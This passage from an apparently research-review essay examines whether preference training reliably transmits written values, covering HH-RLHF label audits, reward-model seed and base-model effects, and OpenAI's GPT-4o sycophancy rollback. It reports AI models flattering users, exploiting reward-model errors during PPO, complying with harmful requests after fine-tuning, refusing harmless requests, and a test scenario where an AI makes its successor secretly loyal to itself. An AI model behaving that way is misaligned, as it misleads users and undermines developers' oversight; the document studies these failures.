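A reward model also has to learn from the labels, and one audit of that step has produced a widely quoted figure. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two small open reward models from a project called OpenAssistant. Both had trained on general writing tasks, and the second had also trained on HH-RLHF. The first scored the human-preferred reply higher in 57 percent of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs and the second in 74 percent. "Alignment resistance" is their name for the remaining 26 percent, in which the trained reward model scored the rejected reply higher. (Their abstract ties the figure to pairs where an AI labeller disagreed with people, but the calculation covers every pair.)

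The 26 percent divides into 18 percent that both models got wrong and 8 percent that only the second got wrong, so training on the labels made the result worse for about one pair in twelve. The 26 percent measures how often a reward model disagrees with the labels, whatever the labels express, so it doesn't show that 26 percent of the labels violate Anthropic's instructions. When people disagree on a quarter or a third of comparisons, even a reward model that perfectly captured majority taste would contradict many individual labels.

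Some of the disagreement does seem to come from the labels, though. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each reply as helpful or not and as harmless or not, and derived a preference from the marks. When the marks gave a clear preference, it matched the human label in 86 percent of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34 percent of those that both got wrong. The human labels in those pairs may have been poor, or GPT-4 and the reward models may share a bias from similar training text. The marks gave no preference in 73 percent of pairs. Revel and colleagues read samples and found that the two replies were often indistinguishable, in which case a labeller who has to choose between them adds mostly noise.

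They also found real progress. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless reply scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. But the scores still depended on tone. When another language model reworded a sample of replies without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with people dropped by three points. If the rewording made a preferred reply sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to scoring it below the rejected reply rose by about 13 percent. This could count against corrections, such as one about compound interest, because they are hard to phrase as cheerfully as congratulations.

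### What models learned from these labels

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four base models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons to see what carried over into the finished models. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied either PPO or DPO. They tested the models before, between and after these stages. The changes below are averages over the four models and both methods.

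| What the test measured | Test material | Change after all training | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Leaks of private information | 1,800 requests for a user's details | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Recognising wrong acts | 983 descriptions of immoral acts | Errors down 31% | Both stages helped |
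| Toxic language | About 1,200 provocative prompts | No clear change | None |

Models that had agreed with fewer than 40 percent of the stereotypes agreed with more than 80 percent after training. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is the cause, because labels for helpfulness make a model more inclined to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues had already examined preference data for sycophancy in 2023, and both Li and colleagues and Movva and colleagues cite that work when they discuss how preference training can unintentionally produce sycophancy.

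A simpler possible explanation for both the one clear success and the largest failure is that the model merely learned to say yes more often. A model loses marks on the stereotype test by answering yes to "do you agree?". The morality test asks whether each act is against human morality, and every act in it is wrong, so yes is always correct. Saying yes more often would therefore lower the stereotype score and raise the morality score, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. Adding a few hundred harmless acts to the morality test would help separate moral judgement from a tendency to say yes.

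The result for truthfulness also conflicts with an earlier one. Bai and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on much the same comparisons and found that scores on the same benchmark, TruthfulQA, rose for large models, with bigger gains at bigger sizes. Li and colleagues expected their trends to hold in larger models, but for truthfulness this is evidence against that. Size may not fully explain the difference, because Bai and colleagues did not first train their models to imitate the preferred replies, the stage at which Li and colleagues saw most of the decline. A model that learns to imitate a preferred reply also learns its mistakes, even if the reply was preferred only because the alternative was worse.

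PPO and DPO were the main cause of the privacy leaks, but imitation caused most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes, and preference training mostly preserved that increase. This limits what the study can prove about comparisons in particular.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter

OpenAI's written value was much more explicit. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported on the 63-page Model Spec of February 2025 under a headline about making ChatGPT less sycophantic. OpenAI published another version, *Model Spec* (2025), on April 11. Two weeks later it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and it also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions.

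OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and describes an attempt to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. It says OpenAI starts from the principles in the Model Spec and teaches models to apply them partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It attributes the failure to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

The second explanation, from May 2, is more detailed. OpenAI trains with many reward signals, which cover whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations, fresher data and the new reward based on clicks. OpenAI pointed to the weakening of the main reward signal and to the clicks themselves, which had probably amplified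 the shift toward agreement.

Suppose such a mixture combines a main reward that scores the corrected savings letter 2 points above the flattering one with a click reward that scores it 3 points below. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but if the main reward has 80 percent of the weight, the corrected letter leads by 1 point. At 60 percent the two letters tie, and at 50 percent the flattering letter leads by half a point. A series of adjustments that each look small can therefore change the order of the letters without anyone deciding to favour flattery.

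OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release for several reasons. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it required before launch measured sycophancy. It also compared a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the old one, and the users liked the new model. But this comparison relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were largely the same kind of evidence used in training. If users' clicks reward flattery, a test based on those clicks will also favour a flattering model.

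Expert testers, whose job included judging whether the model fitted the Model Spec, came closest to catching the problem. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI considered their concerns alongside the good metrics and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

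It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably an improvement, but satisfaction over any period is still different from the written value, since the user with the savings plan might be satisfied until the tenth year.

### A value that nobody wrote down

The GPT-4o update was a single release, so it shows a failure of fidelity but provides little evidence about repeatability. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with the same signals or without the click reward, so we don't know how much each change contributed to the failure. The clicks were also ratings of single replies, not comparisons between two.

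The HH-RLHF experiments provide better evidence about repetition. Li and colleagues started from four base models and used two training methods, and agreement with stereotypes rose sharply after training, though Anthropic had not asked for this. If this was sycophancy, or even just a tendency to say yes, then a process can repeatedly transmit a value that nobody wrote down. Like the hypothetical process A, such a process would score very well on a test of repeatability alone.

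That consistency probably comes from the dataset more than from preference training in general. Movva and colleagues found that labels in Community Alignment count against replies that take a critical stance, and that optimistic framings without criticism gain 12 points. Reddit users, whose votes make up another of the seven datasets, prefer the critical replies. Two developers who both wrote "tell users when they are wrong" could therefore each train on a different one of these datasets and get opposite, repeatable results. Mixing the datasets might cancel out the preference or produce something neither developer expected.

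### Repairing the labels

Careless labelling may explain part of the gap between the labels and the written value, and clearer instructions or better training could reduce it. Anthropic's workers had almost no definitions to work from, while the five annotators in Obi and colleagues' audit discussed their categories at length and then applied them very consistently. But sorting texts by subject is easier than choosing the more honest of two replies, and consistent labellers can still share a mistake. Anthropic's workers also had a clear instruction about lying, but many of them lacked the time or knowledge to find out whether a fluent reply was true.

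*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether labellers can change how they judge. Participants compared short journeys by a vehicle on a grid, where each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. As in Knox and colleagues' example of the two paths, people could judge a journey by its total points or by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible driving. The researchers chose one of these standards and tried to get participants to use it, without changing what participants wanted the vehicle to achieve.

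Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three approaches. Showing people the calculated totals or regrets brought their choices close to the chosen standard, as did teaching them the standard beforehand. Rewording the question helped in some settings but did not have a significant effect for every standard. The first approach requires the true rewards, which a developer collecting preferences does not know, so the researchers treat it mainly as a proof of concept.

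Each approach has a rough counterpart for honest correction. A developer could show labellers the savings account's real growth beside the two letters, train them on worked examples of corrections, or ask them which letter would leave the user better informed instead of which is better. The grid experiments suggest that the first two would have more effect than the third. For checkable facts, the first is also more practical than it was on the grid, because a calculator or reference work can supply what the labeller needs.

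In a follow-up experiment, people learned a standard in one setting and then had to apply it in another. Their choices no longer followed it, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. A written value has to apply to subjects as different as savings plans, medical questions and failing friendships, so labellers who learn it from a few subjects may not carry it over to the rest. The experiments measured how well people followed a mathematical rule, which leaves less to interpret than a sentence in a constitution. The choice of standard also matters little in most current language-model training, which scores one reply at a time.

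Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers once they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should have. This could help a developer whose labellers accept the written value, but with other labellers it adds another value that the document doesn't mention.

Developers can also correct labels after collecting them. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' replies, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, and that voters often chose unsafe answers over proper refusals. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent (guessing would score 25 percent), and its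 other scores stayed about the same. Evidently, correcting a relatively small number of labels can help considerably when the fault is recognisable. Missing corrections are harder to repair this way, because reversing a label cannot help when neither reply mentions the mistake.

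## Same comparisons, different random seeds

Two models trained on the same comparisons can differ by chance, even after a developer has repaired the labels. A new random seed changes the order of the pairs and the initial weights of the layer that produces a reward model's scores.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful test of these effects in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. At each size, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size. One of their preference datasets came from HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons.

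The 25 reward models did almost equally well on held-out pairs similar to their training data. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, picked the preferred reply 69.2 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the seed hardly matters.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write up to 32 new replies to each prompt, and used each reward model to pick the best one. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same reply.

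| Replies to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 54% | 13% |
| 32 | 47% | 35% | 3% |

Agreement falls partly because longer lists have more near-ties at the top, so these figures can overstate the disagreement. The scores show closer agreement. A typical reward model scored its top choice among 32 replies 1.7 points above a random reply. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave that choice about 89 percent of that advantage, and those with different pretraining seeds gave it about 81 percent. The top choice therefore still scored well under other reward models, but up to a fifth of its apparent advantage depended on which model scored it.

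Eisenstein and colleagues call this problem underspecification. The training data determines how a reward model scores familiar replies but not how it scores unfamiliar ones, so agreement on familiar prompts is weak evidence of agreement on new ones. All 25 reward models could give the savings letter with the note about interest the higher score and still differ in how they score replies to a user whose figures are right.

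### How the disagreement reaches the trained model

Suppose reward models A and B both score the corrected savings letter 2 points above the flattering one. The labelled pairs include no letters that correct the mistake and then praise the user for three paragraphs. By chance, A scores such letters very highly and B does not.

During PPO, the language model writes a few letters of this kind. If A provides the reward, PPO makes them more probable, so the updated model writes more of them, and some go further in the same direction. As its replies become less like the ones labellers compared, A's scores depend more on extrapolation and can become less accurate. A run that uses B never reinforces the praise, though it may exploit some error of B's instead. The two finished models behave differently even though the developer used the same comparisons for both.

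Eisenstein and colleagues tracked this process while training models to summarise Reddit posts. Every 2,000 training steps, they took five new summaries of each post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. It was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

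### Why averaging helps only in part

One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. If one of five reward models overrates a flattering letter by 5 points and the other four score it correctly, the average is 1 point too high. Averaging works best when the members make different mistakes, so Eisenstein and colleagues expected ensembles to work better when their members had different pretraining seeds.

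They were right. In the summarisation task, they used a single reward model or an ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the pick with a summary from the starting model. The pick won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90 percent with one that varied the pretraining seed. Ensembles helped far more when PPO had more freedom to exploit errors. On the helpfulness data, with the smallest reward models and a weak penalty, the larger model's average score was −0.35 after training on a single reward model, 0.04 with the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 1.22 with the pretraining-seed ensemble.

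But if all five members overrate the flattering letter by 5 points, so does their average. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected replies were in list form, so the labels gave little reason to favour lists. After PPO with the ensemble as the reward, around half of the replies were lists, as they were with three of its five members used alone. Training with the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once replies are far from the training data. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a useful warning, but the members may also agree because they have all learned the same rival value.

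Other work suggests that models share tendencies that chance does not easily change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They did not aim to vary the seed, but their result is evidence against the idea that models that fit the same data can always have very different values.

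### Ten scores for the same reply

A later study appears to find much greater disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on identical data and had them all score the same preferred replies. The variance among a reply's ten scores ranged from 3 to 14.

These raw variances mean little, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Suppose one reward model gives the corrected savings letter 7 and the flattering one 5, while another gives them 2 and 0. The variance of the corrected letter's two scores is 12.5, near the top of the reported range. Yet both reward models score it 2 points higher than the flattering letter, and ideal training on either would produce the same language model.

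Banerjee and colleagues removed the constants by subtracting each rejected reply's score from the preferred reply's. If the reward models had differed only by constants, all ten would have given the same gap for each pair. The gaps still varied, which the paper calls substantial but does not quantify. Some of this variation may be in the size of the preference rather than its direction, but size matters too, because a larger gap changes the trained model more.

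The ten reward models also shared one network. Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete reward model, attached nine more scoring layers, froze everything else and trained the ten layers for half a pass through the data. The shared network rules out the differences in pretraining that mattered most in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, so the experiment could understate how much ten complete training runs would vary. It could also overstate that variation, because scoring layers on a frozen network should approach the same best fit if they train for long enough, and half a pass may be too short.

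The same study repeated PPO 80 times in each of several settings. When the researchers trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the average of the ten scores, about 29 percent of runs scored below the starting model on a larger reward model. Strengthening the penalty for drift wherever the ten scores varied more reduced that share to 5 percent, with about the same average reward. This looks like an easy way to make training more repeatable, but some of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty overall. The formula multiplies the penalty by the raw variance, which includes the meaningless constants and is usually well above 1.

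### Safety after fine-tuning

Reward scores measure behaviour only indirectly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how often models comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73 percent of the requests after one run and 82 percent after another, a difference of about 40 requests.

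The researchers trained on demonstrations, not comparisons, and left out anything related to safety. The result therefore shows how chance can affect a value that the training data doesn't address. Comparisons about honest correction might produce steadier results for honesty while still letting other values vary this much.

Part of the nine-point range may come from randomness in the test. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models while changing only this randomness, and found that their decisions were highly unstable on 7 to 12 percent of prompts. Fraser and colleagues also found that scores changed when they tested a single model five times. A seed study can avoid this problem by always taking the most probable token, as *Thinking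 in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did. Its benchmark scores varied between training runs by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report, so training still had a real effect. However, the benchmark did not measure a value.

The random seed can affect one side of a value more than the other. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared pairs of safety-training runs on the model Qwen3-8B that differed only in seed. Within a pair, the rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. The equivalent for honest correction would be two models that catch mistakes equally often but differ in how often they object to users who are right.

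### Repeated preference training

Researchers who repeat preference training usually do so to check a result about something other than values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closest to testing values. In its three-seed check, political agreement scores varied least after DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark stayed the same across five seeds, while a measure of how well reward models resolve subtle preferences varied by 0.072. The stable TruthfulQA scores are mildly encouraging for honesty, but results on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions are much easier to repeat than a judgement about when to interrupt a pleased user.

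Runs with the same overall score can also differ on particular types of question. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of the preference-training method SimPO that both scored 57.2 percent overall but differed by 2 points on questions involving four events. Two runs of KTO, another preference-training method, differed by 6.5 points on those questions but scored the same on questions involving six events.

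The largest set of repeated runs concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same SFT and DPO. Models that shared a pretraining run but had different post-training seeds refused almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seeds also differed. The 0.984 correlation is evidence against strong path dependence in this kind of post-training, and it is consistent with the expectation that chance matters less in DPO than in PPO. But the safety examples were in the SFT stage, so the agreement is little evidence of what models would learn from comparisons alone.

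Character training trains a model toward a written personality. No published study appears to have repeated it with many random seeds and measured the resulting values. *Open Character Training* (2025) comes closest, but it varied the base model, not the seed. It found that training made the ranking of traits more similar across three base models, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

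### Are seeds a small matter beside datasets?

Some evidence suggests that changing the data affects a model much more than changing the seed, which may make all this variation seem minor. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made both models more harmful with every seed. When they kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own, Llama's harmfulness stayed much lower, so the content of the answers mattered far more than chance. The preference datasets that Movva and colleagues compared can even favour opposite attitudes to criticism, and none of these seed studies found a reversal that large.

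For other kinds of behaviour, the fine-tuning dataset can matter less than pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, although averages over the seeds were steadier. Models with the same pretraining had clearly similar patterns of bias, but grouping models by instruction data matched those patterns only slightly better than grouping them at random. The study trained models on demonstrations instead of preference comparisons, and it did not measure values.

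Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining dataset accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how often their models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. When they compared one model from each of two pretraining datasets to judge which dataset led to more refusals, the result contradicted the six-model averages 23 percent of the time, so a developer who trained only one model on each dataset would often have chosen the wrong one. However, all the models used the same preference data, so the experiment cannot show how much changing that data would matter.

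Even if the choice of dataset has a large effect, the seed still matters to a developer who has already made that choice. Suppose one dataset leads to about 40 objections in the 100 test conversations and another to about 80, and the seed can raise or lower either total by 9. The dataset has the larger effect, but a developer who chose the second one still doesn't know whether the next run will produce 71 objections or 89.

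## Same comparisons, different base models

Changing the base model while keeping the same comparisons can alter the result in two ways. First, the language model behaves differently before RLHF, so the optimal-policy formula predicts different final behaviour even if the reward is the same. Second, the reward may differ, because developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, adding a layer that outputs a score, and training it on the comparisons. What the model learned in pretraining can therefore affect how it scores replies unlike any in the comparisons.

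*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models keep values from the language models they start as. The researchers surveyed public reward models and then trained their own, all on the same data.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, starts with a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers use the reward model to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply. This ranks all one-token answers, with no randomness from sampling. In the earlier study that introduced the method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. Another from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons but built on Meta's Llama, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

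To find out how general this difference was, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They grouped the answers using dictionaries that psychologists had compiled to study human values. One dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Another covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. To save computation, they scored only words from these dictionaries in most of the survey.

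A reward model might score "freedom" highly just because the word is common. The questions about the worst thing check for this, because such a model should also score "freedom" highly as the worst thing in the world.

### Ten public reward models

The survey covered ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. On a question about the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on a question about the worst thing, so familiarity with the words alone can't explain them.

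The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages were about two-fifths of a standard deviation apart. Two bell curves that far apart overlap a lot, and a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61 percent of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring answers, averaging 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

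Results from the other dictionary are harder to interpret. When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based models placed authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models placed care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction when the models ranked words as the worst thing. A reward model that ranks authority words highly as both the best and the worst thing doesn't clearly value authority.

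The survey alone can't show that the base model caused the difference between the two groups, because the models also differed in size and training. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, and the developers used various datasets and methods.

### The same difference before reward training

If reward models inherit these preferences, the language models they were built from should have them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that small versions of Llama and Gemma assigned to each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma communion words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

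They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. DPO relies on the fact that, for any two models, some reward would turn one into the other, and this reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for each answer. The raw ratio exaggerates changes in answers that neither model would ever give, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

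score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "Love" 80 percent of the time and Llama 20 percent, the score is about −0.69. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama scores only about 0.000003.

Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for turning the small Gemma into the small Llama, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so the result is less likely to be specific to small models.

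### Training on identical comparisons

In their controlled runs, Christian and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama with 3 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. They trained a reward model from each on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Skywork dataset has about 77,000 comparisons. They also took subsets of about 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

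In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through, before the gap had closed.

| Reward models compared | Number of comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
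|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, but shrinks with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team with a different method | More than 630,000 | Large |

The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. This estimate did not hold for Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others did not narrow at all in the Skywork runs.

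The pair trained on more than 630,000 comparisons is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that 630,000 comparisons are too few. Its training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve the base model's values.

Runs with more data also trained for more steps, because each run went through its comparisons twice. The Skywork runs levelled off early, which suggests that longer training on the same comparisons would not have helped much.

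Each run also used a fixed random seed, so the controlled experiment doesn't show how much reward models built on the same base would vary. Reward models that differ only by seed can disagree about unfamiliar replies, so some of the gap in any one pair could be chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the same difference appeared in the public reward models, the original language models and the controlled runs.

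The researchers trained their reward models with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it might preserve more of the base model than full training. In their study of cognitive biases, Itzhak and colleagues also examined fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. These models again resembled each other more when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data, so LoRA is unlikely to fully explain the base model's influence.

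A more serious limit is that ranking one-word answers is very different from deciding whether to correct a pleased user. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but a reward model could score "Freedom" above "Love" and still score the two savings letters correctly.

### Telling a friend about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a choice much closer to honest correction. In their test, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake, poem or presentation. The speaker's true opinion is a rating from one to five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing".

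The researchers explained these choices with a mathematical model of human politeness. It gives each phrase u a probability that depends on three goals:

P(u) ∝ exp(α[w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · impression])

Information is how well the phrase conveys the true rating, kindness is how good a rating it implies, and impression is how well it makes the speaker seem to balance honesty and kindness. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each goal matters, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. Calling a one-star cake "amazing" is kind but uninformative. In earlier experiments, people who wanted to be both kind and informative tended to use indirect phrases like "not amazing".

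Murthy and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using DPO and PPO. UltraFeedback contains AI-generated judgements that emphasise following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The researchers estimated the weights repeatedly during training for all eight combinations of model, dataset and training method.

Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did with both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback led both models to give more weight to information, and HH-RLHF led them to give more weight to kindness, as expected. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the difference between the models persisted afterward. Each set of comparisons moved both models in the same direction from different starting points, much as the optimal-policy formula would predict.

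The balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project did converge after PPO. On a scale where 1 means all honesty, all four combinations ended near 0.7, whereas after DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama was lower. Every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is one of the Llama-based models in Christian and colleagues' survey. Sharing a reward model removes one of the two ways the base model can affect the result, which may explain the convergence. A developer who trains Qwen this way could also pass on some of Llama's values to it.

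### Changing only the pretraining text

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture, size and training history, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of text by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave well for one model and badly for the other.

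Each test scenario gave the models two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Before any further training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent for the model trained on filtered text, 51 percent for the one with added examples of bad behaviour, and 9 percent for the one with added examples of good behaviour.

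All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and DPO on 270,000 comparisons. The researchers tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text now chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the one with added good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. The effect of the pretraining text persisted through more comparisons than Christian and colleagues needed to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma.

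After post-training, however, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to the behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. A developer therefore can't assume that the worst-behaved base model will still be the worst after post-training.

Many of the synthetic documents described situations like those in the test, which might exaggerate the effect. But before post-training, the good examples helped just as much on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. On those questions, the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent.

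### When the same signal teaches different amounts

Even with a fixed reward, one model can learn much faster than another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that methods such as PPO are slow when the model's likely replies all receive similar rewards. The variance of those rewards depends on both the reward model and the language model.

Suppose the reward for the savings letter depends only on whether it includes the note about the interest. A model that includes the note half the time produces about 25 times as much reward variance as one that includes it 1 percent of the time. In Razin and colleagues' theorem, the minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so other things being equal, it is about three times longer for the model that rarely writes the note. Two developers who stop after the same number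 of steps could get different results even if both models would eventually have learned the value.

The starting model can also affect the direction of change, so comparisons that once taught a weaker model to behave better could make a newer one worse. The 2026 research post *where do llm values come from* describes training an instruction-tuned version of the open model Olmo 3 with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. The model became less safe, even though the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones. The post's explanation is that even the preferred replies were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself.

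In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a virtual coin toss to decide which answers to arithmetic problems earned a reward, so the reward carried no useful information. They trained two saved versions of the language model OLMo 2 on exactly the same stored answers. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other came after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. They repeated each combination 16 times.

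| Model that wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version improved more from the same answers and coin tosses, so the difference must come from the model itself. The researchers suggest that this model already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that random changes sometimes brought them out. Arithmetic accuracy is not a value, but the experiment shows how much a result can depend on the starting model when the reward is random.

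The results were also very hard to repeat. When the later version trained on the earlier version's answers, accuracy in its best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent. The average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. In related experiments with twelve saved versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

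### Weak comparisons or missing ones?

These results fit two explanations. Preference data may be too weak to change what a model learned in pretraining, even when the data addresses a value directly. Or the data may contain very little about the value being tested, so the trained model keeps the base model's tendencies.

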